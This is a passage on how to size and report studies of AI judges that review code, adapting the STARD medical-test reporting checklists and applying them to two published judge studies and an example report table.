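To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 1% of faults, a study needs at least 299 faulty items, all of which the judge catches. More generally, if a judge catches all *n* faulty items, the study can rule out a miss rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence once (1 − *p*)^*n* falls below 5%. (The two-sided interval used above is stricter and requires 368 items.) If the judge misses one item, the study needs 473 instead of 299. At a base rate of 5%, a random sample would need nearly 6,000 changes to include 299 faulty ones, which is why most benchmarks collect faulty code deliberately.

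These calculations assume that items are independent, but items from the same task are not. Suppose a problem report leaves out a requirement that the tests check. Ten agents may all miss the requirement, and the judge may accept all ten patches for the same reason. Those ten errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The formula for a panel's effective number of votes applies here too, with the faulty items from one task in place of the judges. With 300 faulty patches from 30 tasks and an average correlation of 0.3 within each task, the ten patches for each task count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent ones, so all 300 count as about 81. Even if the judge rejected all 300, that would only show that its false acceptance rate is below about 3.6%.

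A report should give the number of tasks as well as the number of patches. In one of the largest studies, Li's judges read 8,743 patches from only 250 tasks. The report should calculate its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, so that all the patches for one task stay together. Running the same judge five times on each item does not increase the number of items.

### What medicine asks for

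*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a medical test's accuracy should report. The list exists because such studies look simple but are easy to bias, for example by recruiting only healthy volunteers as the people without the disease. The paper also states that a test's sensitivity and specificity are not fixed, so readers need to know where the patients came from and which tests they had already had.

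These are the items that matter most for code:

| STARD 2015 asks for | For an AI judge of code, report |
|---|---|
| Intended use and role of the test | Whether the judge blocks changes, advises a reviewer, picks among attempts or scores a benchmark |
| How the study selected participants | The tasks and code generators behind the items, and every exclusion with its reason |
| The test, in enough detail to repeat it | Dated model version, full prompt, settings, and what the judge could see or run |
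| The reference standard | The tests or raters used as truth, and how often they are wrong |
| Cut-offs, and whether the researchers fixed them in advance | The passing score and the prompt, and whether anyone chose them on the data used for the results |
| Who knew what | Whether the judge saw test results, and whether people checking the labels saw its verdicts |
| Unclear and missing results | Abstentions and unreadable answers, and how the analysis counts them |
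| Severity of disease, and other illnesses among those without it | Kinds and severity of faults, and oddities in the correct code |
| Sample size and the reason for it | Numbers of faulty items, correct items and separate tasks |
| Results of the test against the truth, with intervals | The four counts, and a 95% interval for each error rate |
| Registration and protocol | A plan fixed before the judge ran, and any departures from it |

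Li comes close on the last item, because Li froze the study plan before sending the main requests to the judges and logged every departure from it. But the plan is in a private repository, which Li acknowledges is weaker evidence than a public record with an independent date.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends STARD to AI with 18 new or modified items. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes items on who labelled the data, whether outsiders can inspect stored outputs, and whether the target condition is as common in the data as it would be in real use. For a code judge, the last item means comparing the benchmark's base rate with the team's own.

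A checklist does not guarantee good reports. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 ultrasound studies and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the checklist's 30 items.

### Two judge studies against the list

The table checks Mahmud's study of hardware reviewers and the study by Crupi and colleagues of judges on CoderEval:

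| | Mahmud | Crupi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of items | Full account, from 363 candidates to 114 pairs | Full account, from 460 problems to 374 |
| Prompt and settings | Prompts and temperature given | Prompts given, but no temperature or dated model version in the article |
| Choice of prompt | One default, with alternatives reported separately | Best of four, chosen on the same data as the results |
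| Check of the labels | After the judges ran, with results given both ways | Before the judges ran |
| Missing verdicts | Count as errors in the accuracy figures | Listed for each judge, then left out of the error rates |
| Four counts | Given | Percentages only |
| Intervals | For each judge's accuracy, but for a single judge's error rates only in the voting experiment | None |
| Items per task | One pair | About eight programs per Java problem |
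| Reason for sample size | None | None |
| Base rate expected in use | None | None |

Choosing the best of four prompts on the same data makes the judge look better than it is, but only slightly here, since GPT-4-turbo's kappa on Java ranged from 0.15 to 0.21 across the four. Leaving out missing verdicts can matter much more. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave no usable verdict on 22% of the Python functions, and a team that deployed it would have to decide how to handle them.

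Mahmud's late check of the labels changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. The model missed 0 of 114 faults without the six disputed pairs and 3 of 120 with them. The exclusions look justified, but because the perfect score depends on them, the report should give both figures.

Both studies also have a problem similar to recruiting only healthy volunteers. All of Mahmud's correct modules are reference designs from existing benchmarks, while most of the faulty ones come from an AI code generator. The false rejection rate may therefore differ for correct code written by an AI, and a judge could tell the correct module from the faulty one in some pairs by style. Jin and Chen also used reference solutions as their correct programs. Crupi and colleagues included correct code written by AI models but don't report a separate false rejection rate for it.

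### An example report

This report covers Gemini 3.8 Flash as a reviewer of hardware modules. The counts come from Mahmud. The interval for J, the intervals with the disputed pairs included, and the precision at each base rate are calculated from those counts. Items are marked "Empty" if the published study does not provide them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 3.8 Flash at temperature 0, with no tools, giving its verdict before its reason |
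| Intended use | Checking a module against its specification before simulation |
| Items | 114 faulty and 114 correct Verilog modules, one pair per design |
| Source of the faulty code | Qwen2.5-Coder models (97) and engineers (17) |
| Source of the correct code | Reference designs |
| Truth | Simulation, plus a check by hand of doubtful failures after the judges ran |
| Verdicts on faulty modules | 114 flagged, 0 accepted |
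| Verdicts on correct modules | 15 flagged, 99 accepted |
| Abstentions and unreadable answers | None |
| False acceptance rate | 0% (95% interval 0% to 3.2%) |
| False rejection rate | 13.2% (7.6% to 20.8%) |
| J | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.92) |
| False acceptance with the six disputed pairs | 3 of 120, or 2.5% (0.5% to 7.1%) |
| Precision at base rates of 5%, 20% and 50% | 29%, 66% and 88% |
| Flags that named the real defect | 111 of 114 |
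| Consistency | Same verdict in five runs at temperature 0.7 on 214 of 228 modules |
| AUC | Empty |
| False rejection of correct code written by AI | Empty |
| Error rates on newer code generators | Empty |
| Severity of the faults | Empty |
| Base rate expected in use | Empty |
| Reason for the sample size | Empty |
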